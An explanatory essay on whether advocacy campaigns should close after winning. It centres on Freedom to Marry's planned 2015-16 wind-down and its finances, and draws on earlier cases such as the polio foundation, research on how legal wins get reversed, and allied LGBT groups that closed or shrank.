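# Closing an advocacy organization on purpose after it wins: Freedom to Marry and other cases

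## Why a campaign might close after it wins

Most advocacy organizations have no planned end, but a few close on purpose once they achieve their goal. The best-known recent case is Freedom to Marry, an American group that campaigned for same-sex marriage. On 26 June 2015 the US Supreme Court held in Obergefell v. Hodges that same-sex couples have a constitutional right to marry, and Freedom to Marry closed in February 2016. The practice is much older. The Sons of Liberty and the Committees of Correspondence, which organized American resistance to British rule, dissolved once the Revolution had achieved their purpose. In Britain, the Anti-Corn Law League suspended itself in 1846 after Parliament voted to end the tariffs on imported grain.

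A group that closes frees its staff and donors for other work, but it may leave nobody to defend what it won. AI pause campaigns try to halt or slow the development of the most capable AI systems through law, treaty or company commitment. The trade-off in closing matters to the people who run them because a pause would still have opponents after it took effect.

A planned wind-down is an orderly closure that an organization chooses because it has reached its goal, not because it lost or ran out of money. The Opportunity Agenda, a twenty-year-old American group that supplied social justice organizations with messaging research and training, closed carefully but does not fit this definition because it closed for lack of money. According to its president's account in Nonprofit Quarterly, the board voted unanimously to file for dissolution in November 2025, the staff completed the work they owed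 to funders and left with severance, and two allied groups took over the reports and projects. But about 73 percent of the revenue had come with restrictions on its use, cash was short, and funders were losing confidence, so the board had little choice.

A winner usually has more room, since it still has money, staff and goodwill on the day it wins. It has five broad choices:

1. Close outright. The staff leave, the legal entity dissolves, and nobody holds a mandate to bring it back.
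2. Suspend with a recall clause, a decision at closure that names who may restart the organization and on what event. The Anti-Corn Law League came back in this way in 1852.
3. Hand over to a successor organization, a new body that takes over staff, methods or money, usually for a different goal.
4. Leave a caretaker body, a small office that watches for attempts to undo the gain and calls on supporters when one comes. The campaign against Prohibition left such an office.
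5. Stay on, as the campaign against landmines did after it won a treaty. Organizations that stay often adopt a new goal so that they can continue, which sociologists call goal succession.

A group can combine these, for instance by closing and seeding a successor. The closure section of the Global Health Advocacy Incubator's *Advocacy Action Guide*, a manual for public health campaigns, lists similar options. A coalition can disband, suspend its work, meet at a reduced level or move on to a related issue. The guide also advises partners to settle who keeps the archive and how they will decide whether to use it again in a relaunch. This covers most of a recall clause, but it doesn't specify an event that would trigger the relaunch.

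Somebody first has to decide that the campaign has won, which can be hard. *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, a sociological chapter, notes that a goal may be vague, such as saving the environment, and that factions within an organization may understand it differently. In 1865, members of the American Anti-Slavery Society argued over whether ending slavery was their only purpose. It is easier to tell when to end a campaign for a single change in the law.

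### Organizations that reached their goal

The sociologist Peter Blau studied two government agencies in the 1950s and observed that they adopted new aims as they met their old ones. He thought the pressure came from inside, because an organization needs to motivate its members and justify its existence, and it can't do either with a finished task. David Sills examined the same problem in *The Volunteers* (1957), a study of the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, the American charity that fought polio.

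*Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) describes how the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis decided what to do after polio. President Franklin Roosevelt had created the foundation in 1938 and put his former law partner Basil O'Connor in charge. Tens of millions of Americans funded it with small gifts, which volunteers in 3,100 county chapters helped to collect. When Jonas Salk began work on a polio vaccine in 1951 with a grant from the foundation, O'Connor compared himself to the head of General Motors about to see his car "declared obsolete". He hired an administrator, Melvin Glasser, to plan what the foundation would do next.

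For Glasser's study, Gallup questioned a national sample of 2,000 people in 1954, and a Columbia University research bureau interviewed 234 chapter leaders and 1,000 members of the public. The researchers found that the foundation was the strongest voluntary health organization in the country and could probably take on other diseases if it kept its volunteers and local chapters. O'Connor concluded that disbanding a body with so much experience, popularity and scientific skill would be "a criminal disservice to the American people". Glasser then wrote 28 criteria for a new mission and identified 16 neglected health problems. The leaders were choosing a disease to suit the organization. They passed over geriatrics partly because O'Connor thought it would not interest the chapters, and mental illness partly because they expected trouble raising public support.

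Sills finished his study just before the vaccine ended polio as a mass threat. He predicted that the foundation would adjust well because its volunteers had already made it more than a single-purpose association. In a later encyclopedia article, *Voluntary Associations*, he reported that his prediction had been correct and that in 1967 the foundation was a successful health charity working on birth defects.

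Donations to the foundation peaked at more than $64 million in 1954, fell for ten years after the vaccine succeeded in 1955, and did not return to their peak until the 1980s. In 1958 O'Connor announced a new program that added arthritis and birth defects to polio, and promised that the foundation would be a "flexible force" against whatever health problems arose. The program did not win much public support. By 1959 the chapters in half the states were insolvent and owed hospitals about $7 million for the care of polio patients. O'Connor ended that aid in 1960, which distressed many volunteers, and others left when headquarters merged chapters to save money. The existing arthritis charity resented the foundation's move into its field. Contributions rose again only in 1965, after the foundation had dropped arthritis and narrowed its work to birth defects. It is now called the March of Dimes,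 after its old fundraising drive, and works for the health of mothers and babies.

Sills correctly predicted that the foundation would survive. Baghdady and Maddock show that survival involved a decade of decline and a second, narrower search for a new cause after a broad one had failed. Neither account helps much in judging whether a political gain needs an organization to protect it, because no lobby was working to bring polio back, and the vaccine protected the achievement whether or not the foundation stayed open.

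The Townsend Organization, another case in Sills's article, fared worse. It had pressed for national pensions during the Depression, and it lost its purpose as the economy recovered and private pensions spread. It took up recreation for the elderly and supported itself with retail sales, but its membership fell sharply. The YMCA and the American Red Cross also changed their goals, and both grew. Changed circumstances, rather than victory, forced all these organizations to adapt, and Sills thought the evidence too fragmentary to say when an organization will manage to do so. He also noted that few people have studied clear-cut success because it is rare.

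Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash, two sociologists, tried to state general rules in a 1966 article on how social movement organizations grow, decay and change. Three of their propositions concern what follows success or decides survival:

- An organization with a specific goal is more likely to vanish after success than one with broad goals.
- An organization that other organizations created is more likely to vanish after success than one with its own ties to individual supporters.
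- An organization that tries to change society, and holds its members by belief in the cause, is more likely to vanish than one that tries to change individuals and holds them by fellowship.

The polio foundation had a very specific goal, so by the first proposition it should have folded. It survived, evidently because its direct ties to a mass of volunteers mattered more. A modern campaign with a professional staff, a few large funders and a single legal objective seems likely to disappear on all three counts. Zald and Ash drew their propositions from earlier case studies of established national organizations, so the propositions are well-informed conjectures, not measured rates. They also describe what tends to happen, not what a board ought to do.

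### Reasons to close, and reasons not to

Planning to close can help a campaign before it wins. The campaign can hire and spend for one purpose, and its allies need not fear a permanent rival for the same donors. Freedom to Marry's leaders designed it to close. After the win, closing respects the intent of people who gave money for a stated result. O'Connor blamed the fall in donations on an "image problem", since the public identified his foundation with polio, but the simpler explanation is that donors had already got the result they gave money for. Closing also frees experienced staff, and the funders' next grants, for causes that have not yet won.

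Closing also spares everyone from having to find a new reason for the organization to exist. Sills described how officers who want to keep their positions turn an organization's activity toward their own interests, as when a union leader does not want to go back to the workbench. The leaders of a winning campaign face the same temptation, and the people who would have to vote for closure often have jobs that depend on the result.

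However, a campaign's resources disperse when it closes. Research, messages and press coverage can be preserved on paper, but a supporter list is harder to pass on. The Global Health Advocacy Incubator advises campaigners to move contacts to the parent organization's list only with each person's permission, and a single-purpose group has no parent. Relationships with legislators and reporters belong to particular people, who take other jobs. Meanwhile, the losing side may keep its offices, donors and grievance, and can choose when to begin a reversal attempt, an organized effort to repeal, overturn or withdraw from what the campaign won.

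O'Connor objected that closing would waste a capable organization, but capable people can do good work elsewhere. A stronger argument against closing is that no one would be left to defend the gain. How much weight that argument deserves depends on the kind of win and on who else would fight for it.

### How wins come undone

The table below is written for the United States, except for the treaty row, which applies to any country.

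| Kind of win | Who can undo it | How, and how fast |
|---|---|---|
| Court ruling | The same court or a higher one; the legislature, if the ruling only interpreted a statute | Opponents need a suitable new case, which can take years or decades. The Supreme Court overruled Roe v. Wade, its 1973 abortion ruling, after 49 years. |
| Statute | A later legislature; also courts, and officials who starve the law of money or enforcement | Repeal takes an ordinary bill. The risk is highest in the first ten years. |
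| Constitutional amendment | Two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states | Slowest. It has happened once, when the states ended Prohibition less than fifteen years after ratifying it. Many state constitutions are easier to change. |
| Executive order | The next president, or the same one | One signature, possibly on the first day in office. |
| Treaty | Any member government, for itself | Written notice and a waiting period, often six or twelve months, as with the withdrawals from the landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026. |
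| Company promise | The company's own management | Any day, perhaps without an announcement. |

The best evidence on timing concerns statutes. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, summarized it in a 2021 podcast interview with the Niskanen Center. One group of researchers found that a federal program has a 4 to 5 percent chance of dying or changing form in each of its first ten years. If the yearly risks are independent, between a third and two-fifths of programs would die or change form within the decade. The chance of outright termination is about 1 percent a year. Other researchers found that a law's probability of repeal rises for about ten years after the president signs it. A campaign that closes within a year of passing a law therefore closes before most of the risk has passed. These are averages over many laws, few of which had a movement trying to destroy them.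 Patashnik added that a law passed by one party alone is more likely to fall than one with support from both, whatever the total vote.

Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) offers a broader explanation of why some laws survive that period. It deals with reforms that serve the general public. Kelman's *How to sustain reforms* (2008) describes such reforms as lacking powerful interest groups behind them and often running against politicians' incentives. Patashnik followed changes in taxation, farm subsidies, airline regulation, emissions trading and other fields after Congress had enacted them. He found that the lasting ones broke up the old arrangement of interests around a policy and created people with a stake in the new one. Consumers came to rely on the change, companies made investments that would be costly to reverse, and opponents lost their institutional base. Later politicians who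 disliked the reform then found it hard to change.

Medicare, the American health insurance program for the elderly, is the classic case. President Johnson was confident that older people would mobilize to protect their benefits, and Patashnik and Zelizer judge the program a tremendous political success. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 had a harder time, as opponents fought it for ten years in Congress, the courts and the states. The law survived, but Congress repealed the individual mandate, the unpopular requirement to buy insurance, and several provisions that economists had thought important for controlling costs. The ban on charging sick people more, which voters liked from the start, lasted. Even so, Patashnik gives little weight to opinion polls at the time of passage and much more to organized groups with something to lose.

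This suggests that a campaign thinking of closing should ask who would notice at once if its gain were taken away, and whether those people are organized. Same-sex marriage does well on the first question, since every couple who marry acquire a stake in it. Patashnik and his colleague Kent Weaver see the greatest danger in policies that spread their benefits thinly over many people and impose large, early losses on a few. A rule that protects the whole public from a risk but costs a handful of companies a great deal is one such policy. Patashnik's evidence comes from acts of Congress, so applying it to court rulings, treaties and company promises is an inference, but the mechanism does not depend on the type of legal document.

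### What becomes of the money

In the United States, a charity that is tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code must permanently dedicate its assets to exempt purposes, either in its founding documents or through state law. When it dissolves, it pays its debts and gives what remains to another organization for exempt purposes, usually another charity, or to a government for public use. A board that wants to leave money for a caretaker body therefore has to find or create an eligible recipient before the charity dissolves. Directors and staff may receive reasonable pay and severance but may not divide the remaining assets among themselves. State law governs the procedure, and in many states the attorney general oversees it. Advocacy groups under section 501(c)(4), which may lobby more freely than charities, do not face the same federal dissolution rule, though state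 law and the ban on private enrichment still apply to them.

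## Freedom to Marry: a campaign built to end, 2003 to 2016

Evan Wolfson, an American civil rights lawyer, founded Freedom to Marry solely to win same-sex couples the right to marry in every state. He had made the legal case for that right in his 1983 Harvard Law School thesis. In 1993 he was one of two lawyers representing same-sex couples before Hawaii's Supreme Court, which became the first court to hold that excluding such couples from marriage was presumptively unconstitutional. But in 1996 Congress passed the Defense of Marriage Act, which denied federal recognition to any same-sex marriage a state might allow, and in 1998 Hawaii's voters undid the court victory by amending the state constitution before the court could hear the appeal.

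After those defeats, Wolfson decided that the movement needed a new organization with a single focus. In its own history of the campaign, Freedom to Marry draws another lesson from Hawaii, that a court victory was useless if supporters could not defend it afterwards. Advocates in Massachusetts acted on that lesson after the state's highest court ruled for same-sex couples in November 2003 and opponents vowed within minutes to reverse the ruling. A coalition called MassEquality lobbied legislators, worked to re-elect friendly ones and unseated a few of the others. Marc Solomon, who led MassEquality for part of that fight, later became Freedom to Marry's national campaign director, so the people who closed Freedom to Marry knew from experience that opponents keep fighting after a ruling.

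Freedom to Marry aimed for a national win because a state's voters could overturn a state court's ruling, as Hawaii's did, but could not overturn a national one. Wolfson expected Congress or, more probably, the US Supreme Court to settle the question for the whole country once enough states allowed same-sex marriage and enough of the public supported it. The campaign published this plan as the Roadmap to Victory. Public support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 percent in 1996 to 63 percent in 2015, and 37 states allowed it by the time the Court ruled. The plan also had a clear end point, so the leaders never had to argue about whether they had won.

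### Income, spending and staff

A $2.5 million challenge grant from the Evelyn and Walter Haas, Jr. Fund, a private foundation, paid for the start of the campaign in 2001. It was then the largest foundation award in the history of the gay rights movement. The campaign officially opened in 2003, and from 2010 it had two legal entities, a charity called Freedom to Marry Inc. and a 501(c)(4) lobbying arm called Freedom to Marry Action Inc. The table gives the charity's figures from Form 990, the annual financial return for American tax-exempt organizations, as collected in ProPublica's *Freedom To Marry Inc*. The salaries column combines executive pay and other wages.

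| Year | Income | Spending | Salaries | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $2.81 million | $2.73 million | $0.99 million | $0.75 million |
| 2012 | $4.31 million | $3.84 million | $1.32 million | $1.23 million |
| 2013 | $7.72 million | $6.69 million | $1.80 million | $2.25 million |
| 2014 | $5.68 million | $7.19 million | $2.49 million | $0.74 million |
| 2015 | $6.49 million | $6.85 million | $2.56 million | $0.37 million |
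| 2016 | $642 | $0.37 million | $0.14 million | $0 |

The charity more than doubled its spending between 2011 and 2014. In its last two full years it spent more than it raised, drawing down its reserves as the national ruling came closer. The lobbying arm's final return, republished by the nonprofit data site Siviq, implies that it entered 2015 with about $3.2 million, over four times what the charity then held. It took in only $0.4 million that year and spent $1.8 million, including $1.2 million in grants to other organizations. Adding the two bodies' spending together could count some money twice, since related organizations can pay each other.

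Neither set of figures includes a headcount for the campaign years. The Wall Street Journal put the staff at about 30 in July 2015, which fits total salaries of around $2.5 million.

The charity raised about $27 million in the five years to 2015. *Philanthropy's Role in The Fight for Marriage Equality* (Soskis, 2018) reports Wolfson's estimate that private donors gave $120 million to the whole marriage movement. The $27 million excludes the years before 2011, but even with those included, Freedom to Marry was one of many groups spending the donors' money, and most of the others had no plans to close.

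### The promise to close

In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Gay-Rights Focus Turns to Stopping Violence and Intolerance* (2015), Wolfson said of the goal, "Once achieved, we would shut down." The directors wrote in the lobbying arm's final return that they were winding down as they had promised from the start. A year after the ruling, in *After gay marriage was legalized, the best thing happened*, Wolfson again described the closure as keeping a promise he and his colleagues had made while building the organization.

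All of these statements come from after the win, and the evidence from before it is thinner. HuffPost's *Freedom To Marry Shares Lessons From Victorious Equality Campaign* describes an interview from early 2015 in which Wolfson said he had always planned a "smart and strategic wind-down". But an NPR report from the week after the ruling, published by the Baltimore station WEAA as *After Supreme Court Decision, What's Next For Gay Rights Groups?*, called closing the "tentative plan for months". Both accounts could be true if Wolfson had long meant to close but settled the details only when a national ruling was in sight. Neither shows how many donors and allies knew of the promise in the years when it was supposed to be helping.

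Wolfson told the Chronicle that his team "weren't just going to flail around trying to keep ourselves in business", and that he believed this was one of the reasons they succeeded. He did not explain how it helped, but a campaign with one purpose is probably easier to run and fund. The day after the ruling, a supporter argued on Daily Kos (2015) that the group had been far more effective focusing only on marriage than it would have been with marriage as one of several projects.

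The supporter was praising the single goal, not the promise to close, and there is decent evidence that the goal mattered. *Marriage Equality* is a case study by the consulting firm Bridgespan, which interviewed Wolfson and a Haas Fund officer. It describes how major funders called 26 movement leaders together in early 2005, after eleven states passed bans on same-sex marriage in the 2004 election. The leaders narrowed their aim from equal protection in general to marriage, and the movement began working to win and keep it state by state. Bridgespan counts this narrowing among the ways philanthropy helped the campaign succeed.

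The only evidence that the promise to close helped is Wolfson's own account. Lambda Legal and the American Civil Liberties Union, two of the legal groups that took marriage cases to court, pursued the same goal without promising to shut down. Soskis, whose review covers the whole marriage campaign, warns that it is easy to construct a neat account of a success's causes in hindsight. The promise was easy to make and probably helped with funders and allies, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the goal.

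It is easier to see why the leaders kept the promise. The charity and the lobbying arm had separate boards of unpaid directors, so the people who voted to close had no salaries to lose. The lobbying arm's seven voting directors were all independent, and Wolfson, its president, was not one of them. Wolfson did have a salary to lose, about $272,000 from the charity in 2015, but after 32 years he was also tired. He told the Yale Daily News in September 2015 that he had felt "profoundly relieved to no longer have to keep fighting". A younger founder, or a board with paid members, might have found closing much harder.

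### From the pledge to the last day

On 16 January 2015 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the marriage cases, which meant a national ruling by about the end of June. Because Freedom to Marry planned to close after winning, its staff had to work harder than ever for five months, knowing that they would lose their jobs if they succeeded. That month Wolfson promised to pay them for at least three months after the decision, and said they could work flexible hours and look for other jobs during that time. At the 2014 salary rate the pledge would have cost about $620,000 before benefits, which the two bodies' reserves could cover even if donations stopped.

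Wolfson announced the closure on 26 June, the day of the ruling, in an interview that Osborne reported for Gay City News in *Savoring the Capstone of More than Half a Life of Work*. He said that the campaign had achieved its goal and would wind down over the following months, and that the movement's work was far from over. He did not want Freedom to Marry to take on the remaining work. In a New York Times article published the same day, he named laws against discrimination at work and elsewhere as the next task. He noted that nearly 90 percent of Americans did not know that federal law lacked an explicit ban on anti-gay discrimination in employment.

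More than a thousand people came to a victory party in New York on 9 July, where Vice President Joe Biden spoke and the staff marked their "going out of business". The next morning the team met to plan the shutdown. In the Wall Street Journal's account of that meeting, quoted in Reason's *Gay Marriage Activist Group to Celebrate Victory by Shutting Down Forever*, Wolfson said most of the 30 or so employees would leave by December and "a little rump of us" would stay until February. The directors voted to dissolve the organization during 2015.

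The digital team immediately began turning the campaign website into a historical one. The organization closed its Washington office over the summer, and by the start of October it had stopped raising money and removed the "donate" button from its site. Giving up donations that early is a strong sign that the leaders were serious about closing, because they could have raised money more easily in the weeks after the ruling than ever before.

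Wolfson and his managers spent much of the summer finding jobs for their staff. While he marched in New York's pride parade two days after the ruling, Wolfson was getting messages from organizations that wanted to hire his staff, and headhunters and funders later wrote with similar requests. Several employees went to Freedom for All Americans, a new group campaigning for non-discrimination laws, which worked out of Freedom to Marry's New York office until the older group left. Cameron Tolle, the digital director, was already moving there within days of the ruling. He told BuzzFeed News that the staff were "the happiest unemployed people in the country", a remark repeated in Associations Now's *Freedom to Marry Winds Down, but its Momentum Lives On*.

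The Chronicle reported on 2 October that Freedom to Marry was expected to close at the end of 2015. It stayed open two months longer, as planned in July. The earlier date probably comes from the final payroll. The directors dated this 31 December 2015 in the lobbying arm's return, so most employees' jobs ended with the year. But the charity's return for 2016 shows about $135,000 in salaries, three-quarters of it for executives, which is consistent with a small group staying on to finish.

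Wolfson gave 29 February 2016 as the last official day, as did Dallas Voice in its report on the new website. Solomon had told an audience in Dallas the previous autumn that the office furniture was already on sale, and the New York office closed early in 2016. The lobbying arm made its last grant that August, and the bank accounts closed in September. The directors expected to dissolve the lobbying arm legally in 2017. The last official day came eight months after the ruling, and the bank accounts closed about fifteen months after it.

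### What survived and what ended

The directors wrote that their primary goal in the wind-down was to document how they had won and to make the story available to people seeking other kinds of social change. The records they left are unusually full:

- A website with a long history of the movement, an analysis of its messages and advertisements, and practical guides, which opened in January 2016. Every employee who took part in the win spent time on the archives and on written analyses of the campaign.
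- Staff papers, email and online material, which went during 2016 to the Yale University Library and to the ONE Archives at the University of Southern California.
- Interviews by the Oral History Center at the University of California, Berkeley. Its historians had recorded 36 hours by January 2016 and more than 70 by the end of the project.
- A documentary film, which had its premiere in San Francisco on the first anniversary of the ruling, and a six-minute video.
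- The campaign's Facebook page, which the organization still supported when it filed its last return.

These online records are useful to historians and to campaigners on other issues. They would also help anyone who had to argue for same-sex marriage again, because the research on which messages persuaded voters is public. To watch for hostile bills and contact legislators, the directors relied on the groups that received their leftover money. The lobbying arm gave away $1.8 million in 2016.

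| Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Georgetown University | $500,000 | 22 January 2016 |
| The Advocacy Fund, a 501(c)(4) group in San Francisco | $431,000 | 8 April 2016 |
| Lambda Legal | $270,000 | 23 August 2016 |
| American Civil Liberties Union | $150,000 | 22 January 2016 |
| Freedom for All Americans | $150,000 | 22 January 2016 |
| GLBTQ Legal Advocates and Defenders (GLAD) | $150,000 | 22 January 2016 |
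| National Center for Lesbian Rights | $150,000 | 22 January 2016 |

The grant to Georgetown, whose law school had given Wolfson a visiting post, was for a "Lessons Learned Project". The stated purpose of the other six grants was "marriage related LGBT work". Lambda Legal, the ACLU, GLAD and the National Center for Lesbian Rights received $720,000 between them, or 40 percent of the total. All four had taken part in the cases that became Obergefell, and their permanent legal staffs would defend the ruling if an opponent attacked it in court. However, the phrase "marriage related" left them free to spend the money on work other than defending the ruling, and each grant was a single payment that a large organization could use up quickly.

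Wolfson wrote in 2016 that part of the leftover money was used to start a Freedom to Marry Global Fund to support campaigns in other countries. No grant on the list has that name. The money may have passed through one of the seven recipients or come from the charity's own funds.

The directors could have used the $1.8 million to fund a caretaker office costing $300,000 a year for six years. That might have been enough for two or three people to follow court cases and legislation and keep in touch with supporters. The directors preferred to strengthen groups that already did such work. This was a reasonable way to prepare for legal threats, since a new office could not have matched the legal groups' experience. It was a weaker way to prepare for political threats, because Freedom to Marry specialized in running state campaigns and changing public opinion, and legal groups do not specialize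 in either.

The organization closed its offices, ended its payroll and fundraising, and disbanded its team. About 30 people who had worked together on one subject, some for many years, took their knowledge to a range of employers. A recruiter could still find most of them, but nobody could bring them together at a day's notice anymore.

No public record seems to show what happened to Freedom to Marry's donor relationships, or whether it deleted its supporter list, archived it or gave it to a partner. Wolfson told the Chronicle that he was committed to "transferring assets and lessons learned to other partners", which could include the list, though he did not mention it. Some donors would have known the partner groups already, because the same foundations often funded several of them. Ordinary supporters, who sign petitions or give small sums, had no such link. Their most likely remaining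 point of contact was the Facebook page, though without campaign staff it could be used for little more than posting.

### No plan to restart

There is no sign of a provision for reviving Freedom to Marry. Neither the directors' description of the wind-down nor Wolfson's statements at the time mention anyone with the authority to restart it, or any event that would lead them to do so. Wolfson told the guests at the July party that the campaign was over. The lobbying arm marked its 2016 tax return as final and reported that it had no assets left.

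Wolfson remained available to give advice. In his 2016 article he described teaching law and social change at Georgetown, an affiliation with the law firm Dentons, and requests for advice from campaigns on gun control, voting rights, the death penalty and other issues. He had chosen not to lead a new organization, but he worked with advocates abroad, including in Austria, Japan and Cuba. In September 2016 he gave a public lecture at Georgetown on the lessons of the marriage campaign. He said the movement's remaining priorities included legal protection against discrimination and resistance to religious exemptions from it. The article describes marriage in the United States as a finished victory that others could build on. If the ruling came under threat, he could speak, write and advise, but he would have had to raise money and hire staff from scratch.

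### Reactions in 2015

Most people who commented on the closure approved of it. Lyle Kan of Funders for LGBTQ Issues, a network of grantmakers, told the Chronicle that he respected Wolfson's decision "not to keep a nonprofit going on indefinitely". Douglas McAdam, a Stanford sociologist of social movements, told the Wall Street Journal that groups in Wolfson's position far more often look for a new cause, and gave the March of Dimes as the standard example. In *Wedding bells breaking up that old gang of mine*, the comedian Kate Clinton (2015) wanted Wolfson to rest for a year and then get the Equal Rights Amendment ratified.

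Two people warned that year about the effects of the win, but neither objected to the closure. Kevin Jennings, who ran the Arcus Foundation, a funder of gay rights groups, worried that the ruling would set the movement back by "creating a false impression that this problem is solved" among the public and other foundations. Marc Solomon, who was helping to close Freedom to Marry, told NPR that "the risk is that the resources will decline if we're not creative". He was talking about how to persuade donors to pay for causes that were less vivid to them than marriage. Mara Keisling of the National Center for Transgender Equality told the Chronicle that public interest in transgender people had grown without bringing much new money from foundations.

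Still, both warnings bear on the decision to close. A campaign that announces its own end gives the public a clear signal that the work is complete, however often its founder says otherwise. Solomon's worry about money applies to defending the win as well as to new causes, because donors who think a question is settled have little reason to pay for watching over it.

Others thought that Wolfson was leaving too soon. In the Wall Street Journal's article, a sociologist compared the marriage ruling with the one on school desegregation, which some Southern states took years to carry out. Reason's writer disagreed. Some clerks were refusing to issue licenses, he wrote, but there was little sign that whole states would defy the Court, and even if they did, it was not clear that Freedom to Marry would be needed to make them comply. Wolfson, too, told Osborne on the day of the ruling that he expected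 nearly all officials to obey it. He said that a few might protest or stall but that "we will deal with it", and by "we" he must have meant the wider movement. Within a week, Lambda Legal had opened a website to track places where officials were resisting, and the president of the Human Rights Campaign, the country's largest gay rights organization, had flown to Texas, where some clerks were refusing licenses.

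The most direct call to stay open came from a small blog. *Dear Evan Wolfson* (2015), posted on 8 August, gave five reasons for keeping Freedom to Marry going. Three of them were new goals: opening marriage to any group of consenting adults, helping campaigns in other countries, and amending the US Constitution. Freedom to Marry would have needed a new mandate for the first and third, and Wolfson's Global Fund later took up the second. The other two reasons were about defending the win. The blogger argued that legislatures, officials and courts would keep attacking same-sex marriages or stalling, and that civil rights laws had never been self-enforcing.

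The blogger's last worry was that a future Supreme Court might overturn Obergefell. The justices had decided the case five to four, the Court had reversed its own decisions before, and voters would choose a new president in 2016. The blogger asked whether that president would "make the right appointments to the Court". Wolfson's prediction about clerks and governors did not answer that question, because it concerned officials disobeying the current Court, not a future Court changing the law.

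## Groups that closed alongside Freedom to Marry, and its successor

Freedom to Marry left the remaining work to other groups, but several of its allies were closing or shrinking at the same time. Two existed only to win marriage and closed after winning it. Some state groups cut back because their donors had lost interest after an earlier local win, and in 2022 one of the movement's largest funders moved its money elsewhere. Freedom for All Americans, the new group that hired several of Freedom to Marry's staff, closed in 2023 without reaching its main goal.

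### Two bodies that existed only for marriage

Chad Griffin founded the American Foundation for Equal Rights in 2009 to argue for same-sex marriage before the US Supreme Court. He recruited Ted Olson and David Boies, two famous lawyers from opposite political camps, to challenge Proposition 8, the ballot measure that had ended same-sex marriage in California. In 2013 the Court dismissed the case on procedural grounds, which restored same-sex marriage in California but did not settle the question for other states. The foundation also represented two couples who overturned Virginia's ban.

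On 3 August 2015 the foundation announced that it would close, which The Advocate, a gay news magazine, called unexpected. In its statement, the foundation cited its "specific mission" and did not mention a shortage of money. It also did not claim that its founders had planned from the start to close it, though they had chosen a goal narrow enough for a single ruling to achieve.

In its statement, the foundation also asked supporters to give to the Human Rights Campaign, which Griffin had left the foundation to run, and to back the Equality Act. Members of Congress had introduced the bill a few days earlier to ban discrimination against LGBT people in work, housing and other areas. The foundation promised its remaining resources to the same cause, without naming a sum. Sending supporters to a named permanent organization takes almost no effort, and no public record seems to show that Freedom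 to Marry did it.

The Civil Marriage Collaborative was a group of foundations that pooled money for the marriage campaign. Eleven funders started it in 2004, and the membership later grew to fourteen. The Collaborative awarded more than $20 million from the pool, and its members' separate giving brought the total to $153 million. That is more than the $120 million Wolfson estimated for all private giving to the marriage movement, so the two totals must count different things.

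Of the groups in this section, the Collaborative has the strongest claim to a planned end. According to Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors' *Civil Marriage Collaborative* (2018), the funders created it on the understanding that it would end once the Supreme Court ruled for same-sex marriage. It shut down in 2016. This account dates from three years after the ruling, but it is easy to believe because a pooled fund is much easier to end than a campaign. The members kept their endowments and could go on giving separately, though they lost a forum in which they had visited grantees together and agreed on a strategy.

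### State groups whose donors drifted away

Equality Maryland, the state's main gay rights lobby, had no plan to close, but its income declined after Maryland's voters approved same-sex marriage in 2012. In June 2015 the board warned that the group might have to cut back or shut down in July. The chair of its foundation told Metro Weekly, in *Equality Maryland may close up shop* (2015), that there was "more than enough work left to do" but no money to do it. The group had already laid off its director, and merger talks with FreeState Legal, another Maryland LGBT group, had failed.

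The board decided against closing. It kept one employee and set out to raise $50,000 by the end of the year, Babcock reported on the local news site Baltimore Fishbowl. That employee left in the autumn for another job, and in January 2016 the two groups announced a merger after all.

The Empire State Pride Agenda, Equality Maryland's counterpart in New York, announced in December 2015 that it would wind down. Its chair insisted that the decision was "mission-driven" and that money was not the main reason. But the finances described in Gay City News' *ESPA Leadership Pushes Back on Charge They've Declared "Mission Accomplished"* suggest that money was important. Between 2011, when New York legalized same-sex marriage, and 2013, the lobbying arm's income fell from $2.7 million to $0.5 million, while the charitable arm's income hardly changed. Donors were still funding education but had largely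 stopped funding the political work that a group needs most if opponents try to reverse a law.

The Agenda also declared its top goal achieved when the governor announced regulations against anti-transgender discrimination, although a bill to put such protections into statute was stuck in the state Senate. New York did not pass a transgender rights law until 2019. The leaders planned to keep the group's political action committee, which gives money to candidates, for "protecting the gains". It would have been a weak kind of caretaker, since contributions to it had dropped from about $185,000 in 2010 to $41,000 in 2015 and the chair could not yet say who would staff it.

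Matt Foreman, a former director, complained that the boards had consulted none of the people who built the organization. He argued that community pressure, more than donations to candidates, had moved the state government. Another former director, Alan Van Capelle, did not want it to take "a decade to reinvent the wheel" when the next crisis came.

Even the Human Rights Campaign, which had no intention of closing, recruited fewer new donors and lost more existing ones between the ruling and the 2016 election. Its leaders blamed a perception that it had fulfilled its mission, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *LGBTQ Groups Adjust to More Married Donors* (2017). Jennings and Solomon had predicted the dip in 2015. Donations rose sharply after Donald Trump won. The recovery suggests that donors give again when they see a threat, but a group that has closed can't collect those donations,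 and one that has cut its staff to a single employee may struggle to.

### The Haas Fund leaves in 2022

The Evelyn and Walter Haas, Jr. Fund, whose challenge grant had started Freedom to Marry, announced in January 2022 that it would end its LGBT grants over two years. According to its *Winding Down Our LGBT Program*, the fund had spent more than $105 million on the cause in 21 years and supported 186 organizations. After a strategy review in 2020, it turned to immigration, democracy and college costs in California. It had not planned the exit from the start, and it had not run out of money. Its leaders wrote that the struggle for equality was far from over, and a spokesperson told Inside Philanthropy (*After Two Decades, the Haas, Jr. Fund Is Winding Down LGBTQ Grants*) that the reason for leaving was not that they "felt the work has been done".

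The fund gave $5.12 million to about 35 groups in 2021. It promised the same amount for 2022, free of restrictions, and a last round of grants in 2023 to strengthen the organizations. Two veteran activists, Katherine Acey and Amber Hollibaugh, argued in The Advocate's *Why Is This Charitable Fund Dropping LGBTQ+ Giving?* that this was far too little and that a departing funder should give at least three more years of support. They pointed to eight state groups, with average incomes of about $1 million, that had been receiving $70,000 to $150,000 or more from Haas. They also feared that other foundations would conclude that the cause no longer needed them, as many had when the Ford Foundation announced in 2015 that it was dropping its LGBT program. Ford still gave at least $200,000 to Freedom for All Americans in 2021 and 2022.

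Wolfson called the Haas decision "a big blow". Ten funders supplied 46 percent of all American foundation money for LGBT causes, so losing one could hurt many groups at once. A campaign that closes and relies on allies to defend its win also depends on those allies' funders, who have not promised to keep giving.

### Freedom for All Americans, 2015 to 2023

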